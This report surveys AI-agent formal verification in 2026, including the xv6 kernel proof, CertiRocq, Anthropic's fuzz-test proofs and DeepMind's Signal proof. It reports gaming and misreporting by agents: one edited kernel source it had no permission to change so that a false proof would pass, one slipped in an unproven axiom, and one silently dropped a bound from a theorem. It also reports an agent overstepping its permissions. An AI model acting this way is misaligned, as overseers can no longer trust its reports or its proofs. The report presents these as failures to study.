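The 894-level series concerns a theorem that four controllers sharing a cluster are safe and eventually bring it to a stable state. Its human proof uses 655 lemmas. A $5 budget is less than one cent per lemma, so GPT-6 Sol might well have got further with more money. Money wasn't the only limit, though, since the cheaper GPT-6 Luna reached level 27 and, in the experiment that tracked costs by level, never spent the full $5 on an attempt.

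When GPT-6 Sol succeeded without the original lemmas, it rarely reinvented them. Across 200 tasks, it restated an average of 11 per cent of the missing lemmas, and in about a third of the tasks it introduced no new lemmas. It can therefore plan small and medium-sized proofs for itself, but it has not done so for the largest theorems in these projects.

### Writing the specification

*OSVBench*, which Li, Jiang and colleagues presented at an AI conference in 2026, tested whether models can write a kernel's specification. It used Hyperkernel, a kernel designed so that the solver Z3 can verify it automatically. For each of 49 system calls, the model receives an English description, the C code and some worked examples, and must specify how the call changes the kernel's state. The researchers planted bugs in the code for many of the 245 tasks.

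The benchmark graded each answer by running Hyperkernel's verifier on several correct and faulty versions of the kernel, once with the model's specification and once with the human-written one. An answer counted as right only if the verifier gave the same result with both specifications on every version.

The best of 12 models, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-pro, got 55 per cent right, ahead of GPT-4o with 39 per cent. All 12 are now old, so current models may do much better. Doubao scored 63 per cent when the code was correct but 41 per cent when it contained a planted buffer overflow. A model that relies too much on the code may copy its bug into the specification, and the verifier would then approve the faulty program.

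People also supplied the general rules that every specification had to obey, such as the rule that a page with an owner is not free. Li and colleagues kept these rules fixed because a model could otherwise have passed by writing rules too weak to expose an error. Their grading also needs a correct specification for comparison, so it works only for systems that someone has already specified.

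## Project report: a Unix kernel proved with AI agents in 102 days

Kaashoek and Zeldovich, two professors at MIT, started with the working xv6 kernel and an idea for a proof method, whereas the benchmark experiments started with theorems that people had already stated. After 77 days, the two professors and their AI agents had proved a theorem about the whole kernel. By day 102, they had extended it to programs running on the kernel.

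Both researchers had already worked on FSCQ, Perennial and DaisyNFS, and Kaashoek co-wrote xv6. Their agents ran in Claude Code, which is made by the AI company Anthropic. Zeldovich is also a co-author of Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

### A kernel that nobody designed for proof

MIT developed xv6 for a course in 2006 and moved it to RISC-V processors in 2019, according to its page *Xv6, a simple Unix-like teaching operating system*. The verified version has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 instructions. It has slightly less code than seL4 but does more kinds of work, because its kernel includes the file system, pipes, and drivers for the disk and console.

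xv6 also has the concurrency that seL4's designers avoided. It runs on several cores, and a timer can interrupt the kernel in the middle of a system call and resume the work later on a different core.

Bornholt, Torlak, Wang and others designed Hyperkernel, the kernel in OSVBench. They based its interface on xv6's but removed unbounded loops and recursion to suit the solver. Kaashoek and Zeldovich kept xv6 nearly as it was. Apart from fixing bugs, their main changes were to remove a debugging feature that ignored locks and to prevent process numbers from overflowing.

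The proof therefore had to follow whatever reasoning made the existing code safe. For example, one check halts the kernel if a new program's memory would overlap a reserved page at the top of the address space. The proof shows this overlap can never happen, because the kernel would first have to allocate more memory than the machine contains.

### What may appear on the console

The final theorem is about what a user sees on a text console. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. If the user types `echo again > f`, restarts the machine and types `cat f | grep a`, the correct output is `again`.

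Printing the right words depends on most of the kernel, which has to find the right program on the disk, load it, create a process, keep that process's memory separate from that of other processes, and handle interrupts. The theorem covers the machine code of the kernel and of seven programs, including the shell.

Users can also make the output unpredictable. Typing `echo xx > /sh` overwrites the shell, and after that the theorem allows any output. A user can also run an unverified program in a sandbox. That program can print anything, including a fake shell prompt, but the output is unspecified only until the next restart.

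The kernel's own invariants hold in all these cases. They imply that no program can corrupt the kernel's memory and that the file system stays consistent even if power fails at any moment. The kernel may still halt deliberately when it runs out of some resources, such as space for its in-memory file records.

This is a safety theorem and does not require progress, so a kernel that froze forever would satisfy it. The proof requires each core to take spinlocks, the kernel's basic locks, in a fixed order, which in practice prevents spinlock deadlocks, but the final theorem doesn't include this. The theorem also doesn't show that one process cannot learn another's secrets, which seL4's confidentiality proof does show within its model.

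### A model of the whole computer

The theorem describes what happens when a RISC-V computer runs the exact bytes that the compiler produced. For the processor, Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the official RISC-V model, written in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets. The model divides each instruction into smaller steps, such as translating an address, fetching the instruction, executing it and checking for interrupts.

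The project added its own models of shared memory, the disk, the console hardware, the interrupt controller and power failures. In these models, eight cores and all the devices can take steps in any order, so one core can change a page table while another core's hardware is halfway through reading it. Power can fail between any two steps.

Shared memory needed particular care because a core may see another core's writes late. The model keeps a list of all writes, and each core has a position in that list. Suppose a location holds 0 and core A writes 5. If core B's position is before that write, B may read either 0 or 5. When B takes a lock, its position moves to the end of the list, and from then on B must read 5.

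Nobody can prove that such a model matches real hardware, so the researchers tested it. They ran 77 small test cases on an emulator, a RISC-V board and a simulated processor design, though not every test could run on all three. For each result, they tried to prove that the model allowed it. They found 35 discrepancies, most of them minor. In one of the serious ones, the model's disk handled requests in order, while the emulator's disk could reorder them. They corrected the model and then had to revise the disk driver's proof.

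A gap in the model can hide a bug in the kernel. RISC-V cores may keep old copies of instructions in a separate cache, so after loading a new program the kernel must make the core discard them, which xv6 did not do. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich announced their first complete proof in September 2026, they reported nine bugs in xv6, but their model had no separate instruction cache. The October revision added the cache and reported this bug, so the first complete proof probably covered a kernel that still had the bug.

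### Ownership, one instruction at a time

The proof method is called MachCSL. It extends concurrent separation logic, which Perennial also uses, from memory and disk blocks to processor registers, page tables and devices. Code may use one of these resources only while its proof shows ownership of it.

xv6's page allocator shows how this prevents the double free that broke the small allocator at the start. Allocating a page gives the caller ownership of its 4,096 bytes, and freeing the page takes that ownership away. A caller that has freed a page no longer owns it, so nobody can complete a proof of code that frees it again.

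Ordinary specifications describe what is true when a function returns, but functions and returns are not built into a processor. It fetches one instruction after another, and an interrupt may divert it at any time. A specification in MachCSL therefore states that the machine can safely keep running forever from the start of the function, provided it can do so from the point the function returns to. The researchers combined these statements to cover everything from the first instruction after power-on.

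Because the proof is about machine code, it has to cover the compiler's optimizations. For example, xv6 divides a number by 360, and the compiler replaced that division with a shift, which divides by 8, and a multiplication, which divides by 45. The agents had to prove that this always gives the right answer. The multiplication works because the processor keeps only the last 64 bits of a product. Similarly, on a decimal machine that keeps only the last two digits, multiplying by 67 divides any multiple of 3 by 3, because 3 × 67 = 201, which is stored as 01. For instance, 12 × 67 = 804, which is stored as 04.

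### Thirteen bugs

The project found ten bugs in the kernel, one in a user program and two in the tools that describe the processor. In the table, an inode is the record on disk that describes a file.

| Where | Fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Official RISC-V model | One core could overwrite a page-table entry that another had just cleared | The cleared entry came back |
| Lean version of that model | "And" and "or" always evaluated both sides | Some instructions behaved wrongly in the model |
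| File system | The kernel freed an inode too early | The inode could be lost until the next restart |
| File system | Programs could create files in deleted directories | The kernel could halt |
| File system | The count of a file's names could overflow | Deleting a name could halt the kernel |
| File system | The kernel did not log a write that failed halfway | The file's contents could later change back |
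| Scheduler | Interrupts came back on too early | A core could sleep while a process was ready to run |
| Program loading | The kernel did not clear old cached instructions | A core could run parts of an earlier program |
| Process clean-up | The kernel changed a field without holding its lock | Another core could be using the field |
| Console driver | Two parts of the kernel used different locks | Output could overflow the hardware's buffer |
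| Boot code | The kernel relied on an emulator's non-standard default | It could not handle memory traps on standard hardware |
| `kill` | `kill(0)` marked an unused process slot as killed | A later process died as soon as it started |
| `grep` | The program stopped at any line of 1,023 bytes or more | It silently skipped the rest of the input |

The console bug appeared only when the researchers combined two finished proofs, one about kernel messages and the other about program output. Each proof was valid on its own, but each assumed that its own lock owned the console hardware, and two locks cannot own the same hardware at once.

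The lost inode is a more complicated case. The kernel keeps a copy of each inode in use in memory, with a count of its current users. It may free an inode on disk only when the file has no name left and no users. Suppose process P1 deletes a file described by inode 7, and is its only user:

1. P1 marks inode 7 as free on disk and releases the lock on it. It has not yet reduced the count of users, which is still 1.
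2. Process P2 creates a new file. It finds that inode 7 is free and takes it. The old copy is still in memory, so P2 raises its count from 1 to 2.
3. P2 deletes the new file. The count is 2, so P2 appears not to be the last user. It reduces the count to 1 and leaves the inode on disk alone.
4. P1 continues and reduces the count to 0. It has already done its own freeing, so it does not free anything now.

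Inode 7 is now marked as in use, although it has no name and no users. No new file can use it until the machine restarts and a clean-up procedure finds it. The researchers fixed this by making P1 reduce the count before it marks the inode as free. No other process can then take the inode until P1 has finished with the copy in memory.

An ordinary test would rarely trigger this bug, because P2 must create and delete a file in the short time between two of P1's steps. Most of the other kernel bugs also occur only with rare timing, unusual requests or different hardware, which may be why they remained in a kernel that students use every year.

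### Who did what

Agents wrote 1,266,274 lines of the specifications and proofs. Conversion tools generated the other 331,166 lines, which include the processor model and the bytes of the kernel. Up to eight agent sessions ran at once.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned MachCSL in detail and decided on the main abstractions, the invariants, and which lock or function should own which data. Agents did all of this poorly. In the file system, for instance, the agents first wrote every specification in terms of the bytes on the disk, and the specifications became so long and fragile that the agents could not finish the proofs. They succeeded after the researchers made the specifications describe files and directories instead. Once a function had a clear specification and ownership rules, agents could usually write its proof with little help.

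The effort figures come from the researchers' own session records:

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 102 days |
| Prompts typed by the two researchers | 6,058 |
| Total length of those prompts | 160,091 words |
| Running time of the agents, summed over sessions | 2,153 hours |
| Output tokens (the pieces of text a model writes) | 235.3 million |
| AI subscriptions | Under $3,000 |

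About 9 per cent of the sessions are missing from the records, so the true counts are somewhat higher. Half of the prompts had 13 words or fewer, and many just asked an agent to finish a particular proof. The long ones mostly explained which abstraction to use or rejected one that an agent had proposed. Together, the researchers typed an average of 59 prompts a day, so they were supervising closely.

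The $3,000 subscription cost excludes rented cloud machines and the researchers' time. The researchers did not report their hours, but two people working full-time for 102 days would put in about 0.56 person-years. At the seL4 project's rate of about $140,000 per person-year, that time would cost about $78,000, more than 25 times as much as the subscriptions.

### How the agents failed

Several times, an agent given a large task kept adding lemmas, definitions and special cases without getting closer to a proof. One agent, asked to show that the kernel stays safe whatever instructions a user program runs, began writing theorems about every possible instruction and every possible content of memory. The researchers typically watched this for several days, then threw the work away and started again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the proof needed three attempts each. The researchers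 thought the common cause of these failures was that they had not fully understood the problem they were giving the agent.

Because of the lost inode bug, an agent was trying to prove something false, that no other process could change a newly allocated inode. It first changed the kernel's source code so that the proof would work. The researchers noticed because the agent had no permission to update the official version. In another attempt, an agent added an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. An automatic report listing every axiom behind the main theorem exposed it. The agent did not spot the bug in either attempt. The finished theorem relies on three axioms, one standard in Rocq and two from the processor model.

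The most worrying failure passed every automatic check. Near the end of the kernel proof, the researchers asked an agent to confirm that all the projects were complete and archive their notes. It replied that crash safety was unfinished. The existing theorem assumed that every restart gave the machine a fresh copy of the original disk, so it guaranteed nothing about the files a real crash would leave behind. An agent had already recorded that the theorem was vacuous, but the note was in a long list of technical details that neither researcher had read in full.

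The console theorem makes this mistake harder to repeat, because it covers files that users save before a restart and read afterwards. But to understand what the theorem states, a reader has to read 4,627 lines of definitions, of which 1,591 describe the permitted results and most of the rest describe the machine. The official processor model adds 21,212 lines. The total is far less than the 1.27 million lines of proof, but the definitions alone are about as long as seL4's abstract specification.

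### Repairing the proofs

The proof is about exact bytes, so a small change to the C code can break proofs throughout the kernel. The compiler may choose different instructions or move functions to new addresses, which affects even functions nobody edited. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubted that people would be willing to repair all those proofs after every compilation.

They moved the proof to a new version of xv6 26 times and could measure the effort for 25 of these updates. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The quickest took two minutes, and the slowest took 12.2 hours because the new code contained an extra check that changed a specification as well as most of the addresses. Together, the 25 updates used less than 2 per cent of the agents' running time.

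Almost all of this work was mechanical, so it is closer to seL4's small optimisations, which took two to three days of proof repair, than to its new features.

Changing a specification or invariant was the slowest part of the xv6 project. While proving the console theorem, the researchers repeatedly found that a system call's specification was too weak. Each revision took about an hour, and the next attempt then revealed another problem. Agents also had more trouble revising old proofs than writing new ones, and tended to return to the original design.

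The more realistic memory model led to one such revision. The agent adapting the proof of the buffer cache, which keeps copies of disk blocks in memory, spent about two days finding flaws in its plans. The researchers then had two other agents review the design. After about ten rounds of review over a few hours, the first agent finished the proof in two hours. Reviewing a plan saved time because it could reveal several problems before an agent rewrote the proofs.

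Agents also moved the entire development from Rocq to Lean, with far less supervision than the original work needed. The Lean version is about half as long and takes about a fifth of the time to check. When one researcher switched the project to Lean, the other barely noticed, because their conversations with the agents were rarely about the details of either language.

### Comparison with seL4

| | seL4, 2009 | xv6, October 2026 |
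|---|---|---|
| Main property | The C code does only what its specification allows, and every system call finishes | The console shows only permitted output, and the kernel keeps its invariants |
| Cores | One | Eight |
| Compiler and boot code | Trusted | Covered by the proof |
| Address-translation hardware | Assumed to work correctly | Modelled in detail |
| Devices that write directly to memory | Excluded | Disk modelled |
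| Verified source code | 7,500 lines | 6,657 lines |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | 1,266,274 lines |
| Proof-to-code ratio | 27 | 190 |
| Human time | About 20 person-years, including tools | About 0.56 person-years if both researchers worked full-time |

The xv6 ratio counts everything the agents wrote, including the general framework and the proofs of user programs. Counting only the lines specific to the kernel lowers it to 109, still four times seL4's. The ratio is higher partly because the xv6 proof covers machine code and multiple cores. Agents also spelled out steps that people would leave to Rocq's automatic search, because the longer proofs were quicker to check. Since agents wrote the proof, its length is a poor guide to how much human effort xv6 took.

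Dividing the person-years gives a speed-up of about 36, or about 20 if seL4's general tools are left out. Neither number measures the effect of AI, because much else was different:

- **The theorem.** seL4's covers every system call, while xv6's describes only the output of a limited set of commands. On the other hand, xv6's covers crashes, several cores and much more of the hardware.
- **The kernel.** The seL4 team designed a fast kernel for commercial use while working out how to prove it. xv6 is a teaching system that already existed.
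- **The people.** Few others know as much about verifying storage systems as Kaashoek and Zeldovich, and Kaashoek had helped to write the kernel. A team without that experience might not have noticed when an agent was going wrong.
- **The methods.** They could build on more than thirty years of research since Kit, including Iris, Perennial's treatment of crashes and the official RISC-V model. The 102 days include building MachCSL, but none of that earlier work.

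FSCQ, the two researchers' earlier file system, is in some ways a closer comparison, and it took several people about a year and a half. The file system in xv6 makes up about 30 per cent of the kernel, and its proof, unlike FSCQ's, covers concurrent calls and the disk driver. This suggests that agents saved a lot of work, but by 2026 the researchers also had the lessons of FSCQ and its successors.

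Nobody has tried to prove the same theorem about xv6 by hand. Kaashoek and Zeldovich thought the amount of detail would make a manual proof impractical, so without agents they would probably have chosen a simpler model or a smaller kernel.

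## AI-written proofs for a compiler pass, open-source libraries and Signal

Other groups used AI agents for large proofs in 2026. A compiler researcher in Athens had an agent adapt a human-written proof to a new compiler pass. Like the xv6 researchers, teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind worked on machine code, but they chose software that many people already use.

### CertiRocq: adapting a human proof

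CertiRocq compiles programs written in Rocq's own language to C or WebAssembly, and its developers have proved a large part of it correct. In February 2026 one of them, Zoe Paraskevopoulou, had Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 prove another pass correct. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* describes the experiment.

The pass gives every intermediate result a name. For example, it turns f(g(x)) into:

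```
let a = g(x) in
let b = f(a) in
b
```

Compiler writers call this A-normal form, or ANF. CertiRocq has an alternative pass that produces continuation-passing style, or CPS, in which each function takes another function as an extra argument and calls it with the result. Human experts had taken several months to prove the CPS pass correct. Paraskevopoulou had started an ANF proof by hand but set it aside because it was too complex and would take too long.

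The new theorem is that if a source program finishes with some value, its ANF version finishes with the corresponding value. The proof relies on definitions of the two languages and does not model hardware. The later passes need their own proofs.

The published version of *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* says the agent's proof is about 6,000 lines long and was written in 94.5 hours, compared with 4,200 lines for the human-written CPS proof. A table in the February draft lists 7,783 and 5,294 lines, presumably because of a different counting method. By both counts, the agent's proof is more than 40 per cent longer.

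### What the template contributed

The main idea came from the CPS proof. In a direct simulation proof, when the source program takes a step, the compiled program must reach exactly the translation of the new source program. This fails for CPS because the translation inserts function calls that don't exist in the source and may choose different variable names each time. The human experts therefore required only that the two compiled programs behave alike, even if their text differs.

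For ANF, suppose the code C computes an expression and stores its value v in a variable x. Let K be any remaining program that doesn't use C's temporary variables. The agent had to prove, roughly, that running C and then K gives the same result as running K with x = v.

Take an expression that first computes e1 and then uses its value in e2. The compiled code consists of C1, which stores v1 in x1, followed by C2, which stores v2 in x2. The proof has two steps:

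1. Apply the claim to C2. If x1 = v1, running C2 and then K has the same result as running K with x2 = v2.
2. Apply the claim to C1, treating "C2 and then K" as the remaining program. Running C1, C2 and K has the same result as running C2 and K with x1 = v1.

Together these show that running all three has the same result as running K with x2 = v2. The second step works only because the claim holds for any remaining program. The agent's first version of the theorem left this out, and Paraskevopoulou had to point out the omission.

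The agent could also copy the structure of the human proof, but some cases needed new arguments. For instance, the translation of a pair (z, z) uses the same variable for both components, so the proof must show that equal variables stand for equal values. Paraskevopoulou worked out that argument and explained it to the agent in English. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026), a report on a related project, likewise describes the ANF proof as mainly an adaptation, but one that required new reasoning.

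Some direct evidence suggests that the template mattered. Paraskevopoulou had first asked the agent to finish the abandoned proof, which was about 1,200 lines long, but the agent kept repeating similar failed attempts. It succeeded after starting again from the CPS proof. This is only one comparison, and the abandoned proof may have been a bad place to start.

Having a template could also hinder the agent. The simplest of the proof's four parts was the one most like its CPS counterpart. The agent copied the whole human version and tried to fix the errors one at a time. It ran Rocq 132 times on that part, and Paraskevopoulou finally corrected two commands by hand.

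### Four days of supervision

Paraskevopoulou typed 114 prompts over five calendar days. Many just named the next lemma or told the agent to continue. A single Claude subscription covered the cost of the whole proof. Paraskevopoulou was doing other work at the same time and did not record the hours spent supervising.

The worst failure concerned programs that run forever. The CPS proof handles them by showing that the compiled program takes at least as many steps as the source program, so if the source never finishes, neither does the compiled program. With ANF, however, the compiled program can take fewer steps than the source. Under CertiRocq's definitions, applying one variable to another takes three steps in the source and two in the compiled program.

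The agent could not prove the bound on steps, so it removed the bound from the theorem without reporting the change. Paraskevopoulou noticed only when the top-level theorem needed the bound. The February theorem therefore covers only programs that finish, and does not rule out the pass turning an endless loop into a program that stops. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, Paraskevopoulou reports using AI to extend the proof to endless programs and to a more complex source language. GPT-5.4 was much more effective at this than Claude, but the work still involved "frustration and limitations".

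Comparing four days with several months exaggerates the agent's speed, because the human experts had to invent the method as well as write the proof. Ilya Sergey's proof about Move, a language for smart contracts, gives another estimate. According to slides by Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, Sergey and Claude wrote 39,000 lines in 27 working days. Without AI, the work would have taken an estimated five to six months, or four to five times as long. Claude handled routine cases and repairs, but new proof strategies still needed human insight.

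### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

Paraskevopoulou's agent had a theorem and a proof to imitate, but most open-source libraries have no formal specification. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and Theorem, a formal-methods company, used the libraries' existing fuzz tests instead. They took these from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continually tests open-source software.

A fuzz test is a short program that passes a string of bytes from a fuzzer to a library. Suppose a library reads messages whose first byte gives their length, and copies each message into an array called `out`, which has room for 100 bytes:

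```
test(data, size):
    if size == 0: return
    n = data[0]
    if n > 100: return
    copy n bytes from data[1] onwards into out
```

The fuzzer tries particular values of `data`. The theorem covers all of them:

- For every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

To prove the theorem, the agent must show that `out` has room for the n bytes being copied and that `data` contains n bytes after its first byte. The check on n ensures that `out` has room, but nothing ensures that `data` is long enough. The input might be a single byte with the value 50, and the program would then read 50 bytes beyond the end of the input, which could be part of someone's password. The failed proof reveals this bug, and adding the line `if n > size - 1: return` fixes it and lets the agent finish the proof.

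A fuzzer would quickly find such a simple bug, but it might never find one that needs a rare combination of values.

Using fuzz tests avoids much of the work of writing specifications, because the libraries' developers have already chosen what to test and everyone agrees that a crash is a failure. But the guarantee covers only code that the tests can reach. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports 239 entry points in 123 libraries, or about two per library.

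### Bugs found and machines assumed

Anthropic published the results in a report on 22 October 2026, noting that some of the bugs Claude found had gone undetected for years. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, for which Claude also prepared fixes. They included logic errors and buffer overflows, one of them in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. These libraries were already under continual automated testing, so the number of new bugs is strong evidence that proof adds something to fuzzing.

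Claude could not prove that a program never crashes while the program still had a bug that could crash it, because the theorem would be false. People using an older version of a library do not get the guarantee until they install the fixes.

Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* that the finished proofs have about 180 million lines of Rocq. Keles (2026) writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Claude produced a billion lines for the project. If the larger figure includes discarded drafts, fewer than one in five of the lines Claude wrote are in the finished proofs.

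The theorems are about compiled programs for RISC-V processors, so nobody has to trust the C compiler. The proofs also need a model of how Linux responds, because each program gets its input and memory from the operating system. According to OpenNET, the project did not formalise the risks from multithreading, dynamic linking or misbehaving hardware.

Dynamic linking matters because of how people use these libraries. A statically linked program contains its own copy of the standard C library, which provides basic functions such as comparing two strings, while a dynamically linked program loads whichever version is installed on the computer. Anthropic and Theorem used static copies of musl, a small C library, but most people run the open-source libraries on x86 or Arm processors with glibc, a larger C library.

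A proof about one compiled version of a program doesn't automatically apply to another, even if the source code is the same. In C, for example, a `char` holds one byte, which can be negative on x86 Linux but not on RISC-V Linux. If a program uses a `char` to look up an entry in a table of 256 entries and the input byte is 200, the RISC-V version reads entry 200, but the x86 version reads entry −56, which is outside the table. The no-crash theorem could therefore be true of the RISC-V version but false of the x86 one.

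### Extending the method to x86

Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 began work on the x86 version of this problem in mid-September 2026. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a Lean proof about complete runs of a statically linked program that uses glibc. Every run that reaches the program's main function must end in a specified way. The theorem allows the program to crash or get stuck while glibc is starting up, but limits what it may print before that happens.

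Glibc makes even very simple programs complicated. Before reaching its main function, a typical C program executes about ten times as many different instructions with glibc on x86 as with musl on RISC-V. Musl's function for comparing two strings has 14 instructions, while glibc's version for the processor that Zellic and V12 chose has 316, with 45 jumps and 12 places where the function can return.

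The proof assumes that processor model and a Linux kernel that never refuses requests for memory. It covers single-threaded programs and still requires static linking. Leip also argues that people have to check the processor model only once, and can then concentrate on the much shorter theorem about each new program.

### Not crashing and being correct

A no-crash theorem is much weaker than functional correctness. An image decoder that turned every photograph black would satisfy it.

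Some fuzz tests check stronger properties. A test of a compression library might assert that compressing an input and then decompressing it returns the original. Since the theorem rules out failed assertions, proving it for this test would show that the library never loses data. This would still not be full functional correctness, because a library that copied its input without compressing it would also pass.

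Claude proved stronger properties in two examples from Anthropic's project. According to OpenNET, it proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the public standard for zlib's data format. It also generated an interpreter in Rust for part of Python and used the automated verifier Verus to prove that the interpreter follows the behaviour of CPython, the standard Python interpreter.

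The second proof needed a formal description of Python, which has no official one. As a further check, the project ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, so up to about 850 programs behaved differently. OpenNET reports that these were known edge cases.

### AlphaProof Code and Signal

Google DeepMind tried to prove a different kind of property for Signal, an encrypted messaging service. In *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced on 10 November that agents called AlphaProof Code had verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. The agents wrote the proof in Lean.

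Researchers can prove that an encryption protocol is secure on paper and still use an insecure program. In simplified form, Signal's protocol creates a new key for each message:

1. The phone starts with a secret c1.
2. It computes a key for the first message, m1 = H(c1, 1), and the next secret, c2 = H(c1, 2). H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.
3. It erases c1, and erases m1 after using it.

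Someone who later steals the phone may find c2 but cannot work backwards to m1, so the first message stays private. This depends on the program erasing c1. A programmer might forget to erase it, or a compiler might remove the instruction that overwrites it because nothing in the program reads that memory again. The protocol would still be sound, but a thief could recover c1 from the phone and compute m1. Proofs about the compiled program can rule out such faults, which a proof about the protocol alone would not reveal.

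The specification is harder to obtain for Signal than in Anthropic's project, because no fuzz test defines what an attacker must be unable to learn. According to Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026), the DeepMind team specified the security properties and the agents proved that the code meets them. Any such specification must also describe the attacker, and the guarantee does not cover attackers with abilities that the description omits. DeepMind published its verification files on GitHub, so outside cryptographers can examine these choices.

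EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proof covers a harness, a small program that calls part of libsignal, Signal's cryptographic library. The harness sets up sessions between two people and exchanges messages between them. The theorem does not cover group chats or the app on a user's phone, which contains different compiled code.

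Kohli and Chaudhuri put the proof at over three million lines, while EconoTimes gives about 6.5 million lines for the whole study. The two figures may cover different parts of the work.

Anthropic and DeepMind each reported on their own models, and both benefit commercially from good results. Anyone with the files can recheck the proofs, but a finished proof doesn't show how much people helped or how often the agents failed. OSS-Fuzz tests more than a thousand projects, so the 123 in Anthropic's study could be among the easier ones to prove.

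### Why the proofs are so long

OpenNET reports that Anthropic's project has about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions. The table compares this with earlier projects. The ratios for machine code are per instruction, so they are not directly comparable with the ratios per line of source code.

| Project | Code verified | Lines of proof | Proof-to-code ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
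| CompCert, 2009 | 5,900 lines of Rocq | 32,000 | 5.4 per line |
| seL4, 2009 | 7,500 lines of C | 200,000 | 27 per line |
| xv6, 2026 | 8,725 machine instructions | 1,266,274 | 145 per instruction |
| Fuzz-test program, 2026 | 18,000 machine instructions | about 600,000 | 33 per instruction |

In xv6, each line of source code compiled to about 1.3 instructions. At that rate, the fuzz-test program would have about 14,000 lines of source code, with 44 lines of proof for each. That ratio is higher than seL4's, although the theorem is much weaker. The estimate is rough because instructions per line vary with the code and the compiler's settings.

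Some of the extra length comes from working with machine code. One line of C such as `a[i] = b + c` may become several instructions that load values, add them, calculate an address and store the result, and the proof has to track the registers and memory through all of them. The seL4 team also checked machine code, but used automatic tools for that part, so it added little to their line count. A statically linked program also contains parts of the C library, and the proof must cover the parts the program uses.

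Agents also tend to write longer proofs than people do. The two CertiRocq proofs are a fairly close comparison because they share a method and a compiler. Paraskevopoulou thought the difference in length partly reflected the agent's wordiness. Some of it may also come from the harder arguments that ANF needed. Unless length slows down the checker or uses up its budget, an agent has much less reason to look for a shorter proof than a person who has to write and maintain every line.

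The xv6 proof has over four times as many lines per instruction as the fuzz-test proof, probably because its theorem is much harder. The fuzz-test programs run on one thread and only have to avoid failing.

At the seL4 team's rate of about 15,000 lines per person-year, 180 million lines would take 12,000 person-years. This greatly overstates the labour that Claude saved, because a human team would have looked for shorter proofs and would probably have worked on the source code with an automated verifier instead of proving facts about individual instructions.

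## Expert judgement: does cheap proof make verification scale?

Some experts expect AI-written proofs to take full verification from a few showcase systems to most critical software. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, made most of the case before the large AI projects of 2026 had reported any results. Written out step by step, the argument is:

1. People left most software unverified mainly because proofs took so much expert labour.
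2. AI can now write proofs cheaply.
3. A proof checker rejects invalid proofs, so the AI doesn't have to be reliable.
4. People can write and review the specifications.
5. So full verification can spread to most critical software.

### Was proof the main cost?

Kleppmann's main evidence is seL4, whose proof took about half a working day per line of C. His "wild guess" is that a few hundred people worldwide could do such work. For most programs, the bugs cost less than the proof needed to rule them out.

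Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that seL4 took years of expert work on specification before any proof mattered. Both work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification. The seL4 team recorded only half a person-year for preparing the specifications, but corrected them and worked out the invariants during the proofs. Which account is right depends on whether deciding what to prove counts as specification or as proof.

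The distinction matters because AI has not reduced the effort of both kinds of work equally. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (2025), by a researcher at the formal-methods company Galois, divides work in Lean into five tasks: choosing the concepts, expressing them in Lean, splitting theorems into lemmas, proving the lemmas, and finding out why something failed. The researcher once tried to prove that a function was associative and found that it wasn't, because of an earlier choice of data type. Changing the type meant rewriting several definitions and proofs. On xv6, too, the two professors had to choose the abstractions and invariants before the agents could write the proofs.

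### Cheap for whom?

Anthropic says its project with Theorem shows that verification no longer takes years of expert effort. The 123 libraries are strong evidence for this, but mainly for no-crash theorems. The evidence for stronger theorems comes mostly from specialists. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes what one formal-methods specialist achieved with a fleet of AI agents, and does not claim that the result would generalise to other researchers.

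In the Galois experiment, Claude Code got about halfway through formalising a 2009 paper on concurrent programs, while the researcher gave instructions and wrote almost no Lean. This probably took longer than doing it by hand. The worst mistakes were rare misunderstandings that produced no error message. The agent wrote them into comments, later treated the comments as true, and built on them. Finding and undoing these mistakes took experience with proof assistants, so the work still needed a specialist. Models have improved greatly since then, but the vacuous crash-safety theorem in the xv6 project also passed every automatic check.

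*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* treats experts as the scarce resource. It recommends that funders try to increase both the number of experts and the number of critical systems each expert can secure. AI has clearly increased how many systems each expert can secure, but there is much less evidence so far about what people without that expertise could do.

### What the checker settles

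Kleppmann considers proof writing one of the best uses of language models, because the proof checker catches anything they make up. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, agrees. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) quotes its principle that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, told Lorica in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026) that Lean now has two verified checkers and that a third is coming.

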